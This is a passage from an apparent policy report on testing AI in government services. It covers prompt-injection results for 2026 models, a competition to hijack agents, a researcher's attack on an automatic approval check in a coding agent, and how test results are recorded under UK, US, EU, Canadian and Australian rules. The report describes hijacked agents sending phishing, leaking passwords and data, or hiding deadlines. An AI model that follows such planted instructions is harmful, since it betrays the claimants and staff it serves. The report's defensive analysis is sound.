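The researchers call their rates an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, because participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Outsiders rarely know that much about a government office. But participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The lower rate counts all the unsubmitted attempts as failures. A skilled attacker would also discard weak drafts, so that rate doesn't describe the attacks they would actually send.

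### Results on the models of 2026

Models' resistance to hidden instructions improved quickly in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users least often of the models Anthropic compared, so good results on hidden instructions don't show that a model is safe in other ways.

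Testers need to plant instructions in documents as well as type them into the chat, because OpenAI's figures show its models failing more often against hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in content that agents process, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For the later GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

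None of these results guarantees that a system is secure. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. The bigger uncertainty is whether attackers will use similar scenarios. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of a setting in Anthropic's coding agent that replaces the user's approval of each action with an automatic check. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed his own attack and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both results can be right, because the firm's result applies only to the kinds of attack it tried. If its 720 runs were independent, they would put the true success rate for those kinds of attack below about 0.4%.

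Testers have responded by making the attacks stronger. OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks because, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), its latest models were already scoring close to the maximum on the commonly used tests. The security company PromptArmor builds its attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successes against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has an interest in finding danger, but its tasks may resemble real office work more closely than short simulated exercises do.

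Gray Swan's competition is now a recurring event, and its latest challenge targets finished products instead of models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a three-week contest with large prizes for hijacking agents together with the software around them.

Willison (2026) accepts that newer training makes attacks much harder. He still advises against using a system where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't prove that a more sophisticated one would fail. For a public body, the possibility of irreversible damage is a better guide than any single success rate. Unlike a bad summary, which staff can rewrite, a leak of the address of someone hiding from a violent partner can't be undone.

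### Advice to buyers about Chinese models

CAISI also evaluates Chinese models and publishes the results, which government buyers could use when choosing a supplier. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. An agency might want one because it could keep personal data on its own servers, or because of the price. CAISI found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

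In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American frontier models tested. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

The announcement was openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a good reason to check which models CAISI compared, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. All four American models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models were notably hard to hijack in the public competition. Participants hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they could try on it, which supports CAISI's warning about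 DeepSeek. But the most vulnerable of all 13 models was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a buyer who excluded only Chinese models would not have ruled out the one with the worst score.

Test results had changed by July 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested models on HijackEval, a private benchmark that uses made-up emails, calendars and documents. From 31 publicly known attacks, the testers chose the one that worked best against each model on a separate set of examples. None of the 31 ever hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but less well than the American closed ones.

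CAISI discloses in an appendix that, in this last comparison, the American models ran with their developers' extra safeguards, such as software that screens for attacks, while the Chinese models ran with none. This matches what an agency would get if it downloaded a model and added nothing, but it doesn't show how the models would compare with the same safeguards. Safeguards could make a large difference. In one test of Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, they cut the success rate of single attack attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. CAISI could separate the effect of the model from that of its safeguards by testing each model with and without them.

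The tailored attacks also covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. Outsiders can't repeat the test because HijackEval is private, although this also stops developers from training on it. An agency could reasonably use CAISI's results to decide which models to test first, then test its shortlist in its own service.

### What a test of the whole service adds

An operator can find out how much harm a hijacked model could do without hijacking it. David C says the worst case is whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. Testers can therefore sign in with the assistant's permissions and see which files they can open and whom they can email. This takes no special skill in attacking models, and the result stays valid when the supplier replaces the model, as long as the permissions stay the same.

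A benefits office might have an assistant that reads claimants' emails, looks up their files and drafts replies. A test of the whole service, using made-up claimants and harmless instructions, might include these checks.

| Part of the service | What testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Request a different claimant's file through the assistant's account | The file system refuses, whatever the model asks for |
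| Connected data | Plant instructions in each source, including attachments and web pages | The assistant takes no action because of them |
| Ways out | Add an invented record with unique details, then search outgoing traffic for them | The details never leave |
| Limits | Ask for a change to a claimant's bank account | Nothing changes until a person approves it |
| Logging | Run an attack without warning the security staff | They can trace every action back to the planted text |

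David C recommends a rule for permissions that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While the assistant reads a claimant's email, it could then open that claimant's records but nobody else's. It therefore couldn't check whether the same bank account appears in other claims, so the office would have to do that in a separate step that does not involve reading the email.

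Limits of this kind work because ordinary software enforces them. If 1,000 malicious emails arrive and the model follows the instructions in 2% of them, 20 succeed. A better model might reduce that to five. A rule that the assistant can't send anything outside the office would stop all 20 from leaking data by email, even with the worse model. They could still make the assistant hide a deadline.

Filters meant to detect attacks can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose five of 50,000 emails in a month are malicious, and a filter catches four of them but also flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to check about 504 emails to find four attacks, and the fifth would still reach the assistant. The filter is worth having if somebody has time to check its flags, but it can't be the only defence.

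Human approval has limits too, because people tend to trust automated output (automation bias) and a tidy reply can conceal an attack. The approval screen should therefore show details of the actual action, such as the recipient's address and the attached files. Ordinary software should produce that description rather than the model.

Logs are the main way to discover an attack the user never noticed. David C suggests recording the model's inputs, its outputs and its use of other software, including failed attempts, since an attacker may need several tries. These logs would contain a lot of personal data, so the operator has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

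Many agencies currently avoid the question by not using AI agents. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by the America First Policy Institute, a US advocacy group, quotes CAISI as saying that security concerns "hinder adoption today" in American agencies, and also blames a risk-averse culture. Caution seems justified for an agent that can open every file and email anyone, but less so for one that can only draft text about a single case. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, says organisations have begun to apply "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

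### Reporting a weakness that has no patch

Aim Labs and Microsoft handled EchoLeak by coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws. The finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier fixes the flaw, and the details become public afterwards. The catalogue number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Coordinated disclosure worked because EchoLeak was a flaw in one product, which one company could change for all its customers.

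The catalogue classes EchoLeak as command injection, a category that also includes flaws in conventional software. That category fits the repair to Copilot better than the underlying weakness. Microsoft could close a particular route from an email to private data, but if David C is right, no one can make a language model incapable of following instructions in an email.

A weakness in a model is harder to report, partly because it may affect more than one product. In the competition, one participant submitted 63 almost identical attacks that together worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. Someone who discovered such an attack outside a competition would have to contact several developers, who rent their models to many other companies. A council that buys a note-taking tool may not know which model it uses, so even a notice that named all nine models might not reach the right people.

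Fixes are also harder to verify than in ordinary software. A software engineer can often show that a repaired program no longer accepts the harmful input, but retraining a model usually only lowers the rate at which it follows the attack. If the new version still followed the attack 1% of the time, there would be a 37% chance that 100 repeat attempts all failed, and the developer might wrongly declare the problem solved. Somebody could also reword the attack to get around the fix. Older versions may remain in use, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

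Publishing an attack can do more harm than publishing a software flaw, because there may be no update that protects everyone beforehand. When Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. They published only 95 attacks, all against the open-weight model Qwen, and none of these worked on a closed model. CAISI and the UK institute received the full set, while each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.

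This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves gaps. An attack aimed at one company's model may also work on a competitor's, but the competitor would not receive it under these rules. The organisers partly make up for this by offering to test models on the whole benchmark on request. Operators don't receive the attacks either, and what they learn from developers varies. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic published success rates for each setting and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave only benchmark scores, and Google reported only relative improvements.

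Operators could respond to a weakness without anyone publishing the wording of a working attack. A useful notice would name the affected models and any products known to be affected, say what an attacker could make them do, report how often the attacks worked and over how many attempts, and suggest what to switch off until the system is retested. For example, a council could then stop its assistant from reading outside emails for a week.

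## How test results are recorded and passed on

Some of the findings in earlier sections reached the people who needed them late or not at all. Police chiefs knew about the bias in their face search software more than a year before the data protection regulator did, and Amsterdam's public register still contains praise for a model the city has withdrawn. Several governments now have rules on who must record a test result and who must receive it, but the rules differ widely in how much of the result anyone has to publish.

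### The documents that carry a finding

Suppose the invented benefits office from the first section buys its scoring model from a developer and tests it on 1,000 of its own claims. The model wrongly flags nearly 8% of migrants with correct claims, but only 2% of other claimants with correct claims. Several documents could include this finding, or should have included a warning about it.

The developer writes two records, a model card and a system card, before the office is involved. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, how the developer tested it and how well the model did. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", a 2019 paper by researchers mostly at Google, proposed the format and recommended giving results separately for different groups. A system card is usually longer and covers the whole product, including its safeguards, as Anthropic's does for Opus 5.5. Neither card can include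 the office's finding, because the developer has never seen the office's claims.

The instructions for use supplied with the product list the expected error rates, the conditions that make them worse and how staff should check the output. If the instructions give only one false positive rate for everybody, the operator has to find any differences between groups itself.

The office records what it found in a test report, then uses the report to write an impact assessment. The report contains the measurement, while the assessment explains whom the system might harm and what the office will do about it. Detail is easily lost between the two. In its risk toolkit, the UK government tells teams to score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the scores. A result of 12 could mean a likely harm with a moderate impact or a less likely harm with a serious one, and it doesn't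 show that the model wrongly flagged 15 of 190 people. The government also encourages departments to share their risks with the Government Digital Service (GDS), but this would be more useful if they attached the measurements.

Front-line staff need a much shorter version of the test results. Suppose the model catches 6 of 10 overpayments among migrants and 24 of 40 among other claimants, and wrongly flags 15 claims in each group. Then 71% of the flags on migrants' claims are wrong, compared with 38% on other claims. An officer warned of this has good reason to look for an innocent explanation before stopping a migrant's payment. But the warning could also lead officers to dismiss correct flags, and an operator that hides the flags from its staff, as the DWP does, can't attach a warning to them. Fixing the model would be better than relying on a warning.

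The last two documents are for people outside the office. The public can learn from an entry in a public register that the system exists and, ideally, what the tests found. The office sends an incident report to tell the developer or a regulator that something has gone wrong in use. If the office never sends one, the developer may go on selling the same model to other offices with the same instructions.

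### A short test record

The office's test report could begin with a record like this one, which is also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Claim-scoring model, version 2.3, from an outside developer |
| Settings | Flags every claim that scores above 80 |
| Data | 1,000 claims picked at random from January to March 2026. Officers investigated all of them without seeing the scores |
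| Groups | 200 migrants and 800 other claimants, according to their claim forms |
| Limit set before the test | Neither group's false positive rate may be more than 1.25 times the other's |
| False positives | Migrants: 15 of 190 correct claims (7.9%; 95% confidence interval 4.8% to 12.6%). Others: 15 of 760 (2.0%; 1.2% to 3.2%) |
| Missed overpayments | Migrants: 4 of 10 (40%; 17% to 69%). Others: 16 of 40 (40%; 26% to 55%) |
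| Not tested | Age, sex, disability, combined groups, deliberate manipulation, whether officers reject wrong flags |
| Testers and access | The office's analysts, who could enter claims and see scores but not inspect the model |
| Action | The model failed. The head of benefits suspended it on 12 May 2026 and told the developer. Analysts will test version 2.4 before any restart |

The counts let readers calculate other measures, including all four that Lighthouse Reports applied in Amsterdam. The DWP published only ratios for its model, and readers can't calculate these measures from ratios alone.

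The confidence intervals also keep readers from mistaking equal test results for equal treatment. The model missed the same share of overpayments in both groups, but the test included only ten overpayments among migrants. The true share for migrants could be anywhere from 17% to 69%, so the test gives very little evidence about whether the model misses more overpayments in one group.

The version number shows when the record has gone out of date. The office sets the limit in advance so that it doesn't choose one the model happens to meet. The list of what wasn't tested may be the easiest field to leave out, but a reader who doesn't see disability mentioned might assume that the office checked it and found no problem.

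### The UK's voluntary tests and compulsory register

UK departments have a common, voluntary guide to testing. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a framework from a community of testers across government. CDDO dates the first public version to June 2025. Its reviewers included test engineers from the DWP and the Home Office, which run systems described in earlier sections.

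The framework has nine modules, including ones on data, fairness, resistance to attack and monitoring after launch. Departments choose those that suit the system and its risks. For major changes, testing usually ends with a formal report that recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or doing more work. If a bias test finds a gap that the team can't remove, someone should knowingly sign it off and give a reason, so that there is a record of who accepted the gap and what they knew.

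Some of the framework's sample entries have too little detail to copy. One reads "Validation accuracy = 92%, exceeding the 90% target" but omits the number of cases tested. If the team had tested 200 cases, the true accuracy could be from about 87% to 95%, so the model might have missed its target.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), launched in 2021, is a template on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. Central government must publish these records. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) defines which organisations and tools the requirement covers. The requirement applies to departments and to some arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work partly independently of ministers. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance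 for public sector bodies* only encourages the rest of the public sector to publish records. A council that uses AI to write up social work meetings can therefore choose not to publish one.

One item in Boban's example of a checklist for launching a system links the testing framework to the register. It covers whether the team has published its ATRS record, but not whether the record includes the test results.

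### The US rules on high-impact AI

American federal agencies must test some of their AI systems under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget that is usually called M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

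An agency can't avoid these requirements just by having a person check the output, because the definition applies with or without human oversight. It can still argue that the output isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. The output of a model that only sends claims to an officer might or might not count as one. The memo treats certain uses as high-impact by default, and an official who disagrees must explain why in writing.

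Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real conditions. If the agency has no access to the code, model or data, it can query the system itself, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. The second method is weaker because the vendor sees the test data and runs a test that may decide whether it keeps the contract. The memo also encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't trained their systems on the test data.

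The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. The memo does not specifically require a comparison of error rates between groups, so an agency could discuss discrimination in its assessment without measuring it.

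The requirements have two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer approves them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the usual practices where it can. Exempting pilots is reasonable in principle because a pilot is itself a test, but Amsterdam's pilot led to investigations of real applicants.

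Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. They must also publish summaries of their waivers and of decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. The memo has no general requirement to publish the impact assessments or test results. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to produce inventories, so the language models that clinicians red-teamed for military medicine need not appear in one. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies declare certain listed uses on a form, but they still had to report each high-impact use individually.

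### What the EU requires developers and operators to report

Of the regimes compared here, the EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring developers to give test results to operators. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what the instructions for a high-risk system must contain. They must give the accuracy the developer measured, the circumstances that could reduce it, and known risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also describe the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", which leaves the developer some room to omit the figures the invented benefits office most needed.

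Under Article 26, an operator (the Act calls it a deployer) must also monitor the system and report problems back to the developer. If the operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use of the system and tell the developer or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the developer immediately, then the regulator. The invented office would probably have to stop using its model and report the gap.

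Police don't have to include sensitive operational data in these reports. But when they search stored images for a face, they must record each use in the police file and send regulators annual reports. British forces, which are outside the EU, have not always recorded such searches.

Under draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a system malfunctions if it performs worse than its technical documentation states. Examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. This would let operators hold developers to their claims, but it would also give a developer a reason to promise 85% accuracy when it expects 95%. A malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly causes one of the serious harms listed in the Act, and an operator may struggle to show such harm from a single delayed payment.

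Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to the regulator. They can use the developer's information and, in similar cases, rely on an earlier assessment, so a public body could complete the assessment without testing the system on any of its own cases.

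Much of this should eventually become public. Article 49 requires developers and public authorities to register high-risk systems in an EU database, and most of the database will be open to everyone under Article 71. Developers must generally upload their instructions for use, so a claimant could look up the error rates in them. But systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go in a closed section. *Annex II*, a copy of the registration list made by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the information that developers of those systems may leave out.

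### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The duties on developers and operators now start on these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, including decisions on benefits and many police and asylum systems | 2 December 2027 |
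| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system already in use on the starting date has until 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then. A city that introduces a welfare model in November 2027 could therefore have nearly three years, until August 2030, to make it comply. The postponement does not mention the Act's section on registration. But that section relies on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so in practice registration will probably have to wait too.

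A developer can exempt a system in a listed area, such as benefits, from the high-risk rules if it decides that the system poses no significant risk of harm. It must still register the system, but the amendments also removed the requirement to publish a summary of its reasons. Regulators can ask for the full assessment. The American memo, by contrast, requires agencies to publish a justification when they decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact.

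An amendment already in force allows operators to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The amendment removes a legal obstacle for operators that want to test for bias, but it "does not create any obligation" to do so.

Under the conditions, operators may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so Amsterdam's arrangement, in which journalists wrote the tests and city staff ran them, is a useful model for outside audits. Operators must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. After that, nobody can repeat the test on the same people, so the counts in the test record may be the only evidence left.

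Regulators will have to share documents with bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality watchdogs, when those bodies need them for their work. Such a rule would have helped the UK's data protection regulator only if someone had already given the face search findings to another regulator.

### Canada's reviews and Australia's test criteria

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels of impact. The department must publish the results of this assessment before it starts using the system. It must also test the data and the model for unintended bias. At every level except the lowest, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish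 their review or a plain-language summary before launch.

The timing is the best part of this arrangement, because critics can read the review while the department can still change the system. The review is less useful if the experts see only the department's documents, because they can then spot a missing test but not an error that nobody measured.

Under *Statement 26* of the Australian Government's technical standard, agencies must keep formal test data separate from development data, give testers some independence from developers, and define what counts as a pass. The standard also suggests running a test case several times when the output varies, and comparing the system with whatever it replaces, including manual work. Amsterdam made this kind of comparison when it tested its caseworkers.

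Agencies "should" work out whether a result is statistically significant, but this is not compulsory. An agency could therefore meet the compulsory criteria and still report a gap between groups that was due to chance, or miss a real one because it tested too few people. Agencies covered by a separate policy must publish a statement on how they use AI, but this describes their use in general and does not replace a report on each system.

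### The five regimes compared

| | Must be tested | Must be told to the operator | Must be published |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No specific tests under the framework, which is voluntary | No general rule for developers | A record of each covered tool in central government |
| US | High-impact systems, before and during use | No general rule in the memo, which encourages agencies to document limitations | Annual inventory; summaries of waivers and some decisions on what is high-impact |
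| EU, mostly from December 2027 | High-risk systems, including their accuracy, security and possible bias in their data | Accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", results by group | A register entry, with a closed section for police, migration and border systems |
| Canada | Data and models used in automated decisions, for unintended bias | No general rule for developers | Impact assessment; for all but the lowest level, an expert review or summary |
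| Australia | Systems covered by the technical standard, against defined pass criteria | Not covered by the testing criteria | A general statement on the agency's use of AI |

Other laws on equality and data protection may require more, and operators can demand test results in their contracts. But the EU's rules help an operator with little bargaining power more than the other regimes do, because developers will have to supply the information to every customer. The other regimes apply mainly to public bodies, even when the developer has most of the evidence.

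### How fully public bodies comply

The UK's register grew after the government made it compulsory, but not immediately. The Open Government Partnership, an international organisation that promotes openness, counted only 59 records when it described the scheme, and noted that a mandate alone doesn't produce immediate action. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports over 70 records in May 2025. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

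The government says it met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool in departments by the end of 2025. The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded arm's-length bodies. A department that had identified six of its ten tools could therefore meet the target by publishing six records. GDS still says the records give "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Auditors could check this by picking some services at random, looking for algorithmic tools and counting how many are in the register.

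The total is also a poor measure of how well the register covers high-stakes decisions. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) lists, among the new records, one for the supercomputer that produces the national weather forecast and one for a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit. Both belong in the register, but neither record shows whether the public can find out about a model that scores benefit claims.

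US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices for high-impact AI or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported what it found in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired another four or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards.

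Other agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products at one laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may be fair, since an office assistant is often not the basis for decisions about people's rights. But VA's chat tools were not labeled high-impact either, and its clinicians could use them to write medical notes.

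Published waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one, for the independent review of a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. The low number of waivers does not mean that agencies met the requirements, because some had neither a waiver nor a complete set of safeguards. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and monitoring as still in development.

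Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updates by the time of FedScoop's report. Homeland Security runs Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to identify people from photos of their faces. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about similar requirements since 2024.

Agencies also differ in how they decide which uses are high-impact, as FedScoop found in an earlier comparison of their plans. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that the memo leaves much of the work to agencies with very unequal resources. Those with the least money and expertise may run some of the systems that most affect poor communities.

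The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories for 2022. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

Australia has a similar problem with its transparency statements, which became compulsory in February 2025. A year later, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reported that many departments and agencies had statements that were hard to find or uninformative. Those agencies would still count as compliant if the only test were whether they had published a statement.

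### Whether publication changes practice

The clearest evidence of change comes from the American deadline. Agencies had to bring their systems up to the standards by a fixed date or stop using them, and some agencies withdrew systems. The inventories alone might not have had that effect, but they let journalists compare each agency's entries before and after the deadline and find the relabelled systems and NASA's unfinished review.

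This is weak evidence that the public is safer. An agency might have retired some of those systems anyway, and a completed testing field does not show that the test was good. VA filled in its fields about three months after its inspector general found that its health service had no formal way to track risks from generative AI.

In March 2026, GDS examined how well ATRS records improve public understanding and trust. Its roadmap describes this as an analysis of the published records, but gives no results. Analysing the records alone can't show how well readers understand them or whether they trust the tools more. GDS could show people a record, ask them what the tool does and how often it is wrong, and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't seen it. More trust would not always be a good result, because a reader who learns that a model is unreliable should trust it less.

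Researchers could study whether registers improve the systems by asking operators for their test records from before and after publication. If operators fixed a larger share of the gaps they had to publish than of those they could keep private, publication was probably part of the reason. Amsterdam's entry shows that an operator can publish a record, learn that it is wrong and leave it uncorrected, so each entry needs an expiry date after which someone must confirm or correct it.

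### The case for secrecy

Public bodies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. The UK's guidance on the ATRS accepts that publication could endanger people's safety, hinder law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people cheat a process. For example, if a benefits office reveals that its model ignores claims under £500, fraudsters could keep their claims below that amount. *Designing transparency for government AI* adds cyber threats to the risks governments have to weigh.

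These reasons rarely justify hiding the results of a bias test. The invented record doesn't list any facts that raise or lower a claimant's score. Its false positive rates describe people whose claims were correct, so a fraudster can't use them to work out the chance of being caught. The threshold of 80 is also of little use to someone who can't see the scores.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the share of overpayments the model misses. If the office publishes that its model misses 40% of them, some people may decide that a false claim is worth the risk. But if it keeps the figure secret, taxpayers can't judge whether the model finds enough overpayments to justify the wrongly flagged claims. The office could publish a broad range and give auditors the exact figure.

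Operators can make the right to publish test results a condition of the contract when they buy a product. Without that condition, developers may object that publishing poor results would help their competitors. Developers have a reasonable claim to protect their code and methods, but a weaker claim to stop a public body from publishing how often a product wrongly flags people.

Reporting security weaknesses takes more care. An operator can leave the wording of the attack out of the published report, but it may have to switch off the exposed function before reporting the weakness.

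Operators can keep information from the public and still share it with regulators. In the closed section of the EU's register, for example, regulators can see entries that the public can't. A public entry could also list which fields the operator has withheld and on what grounds. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a result is secret or the test was never run.
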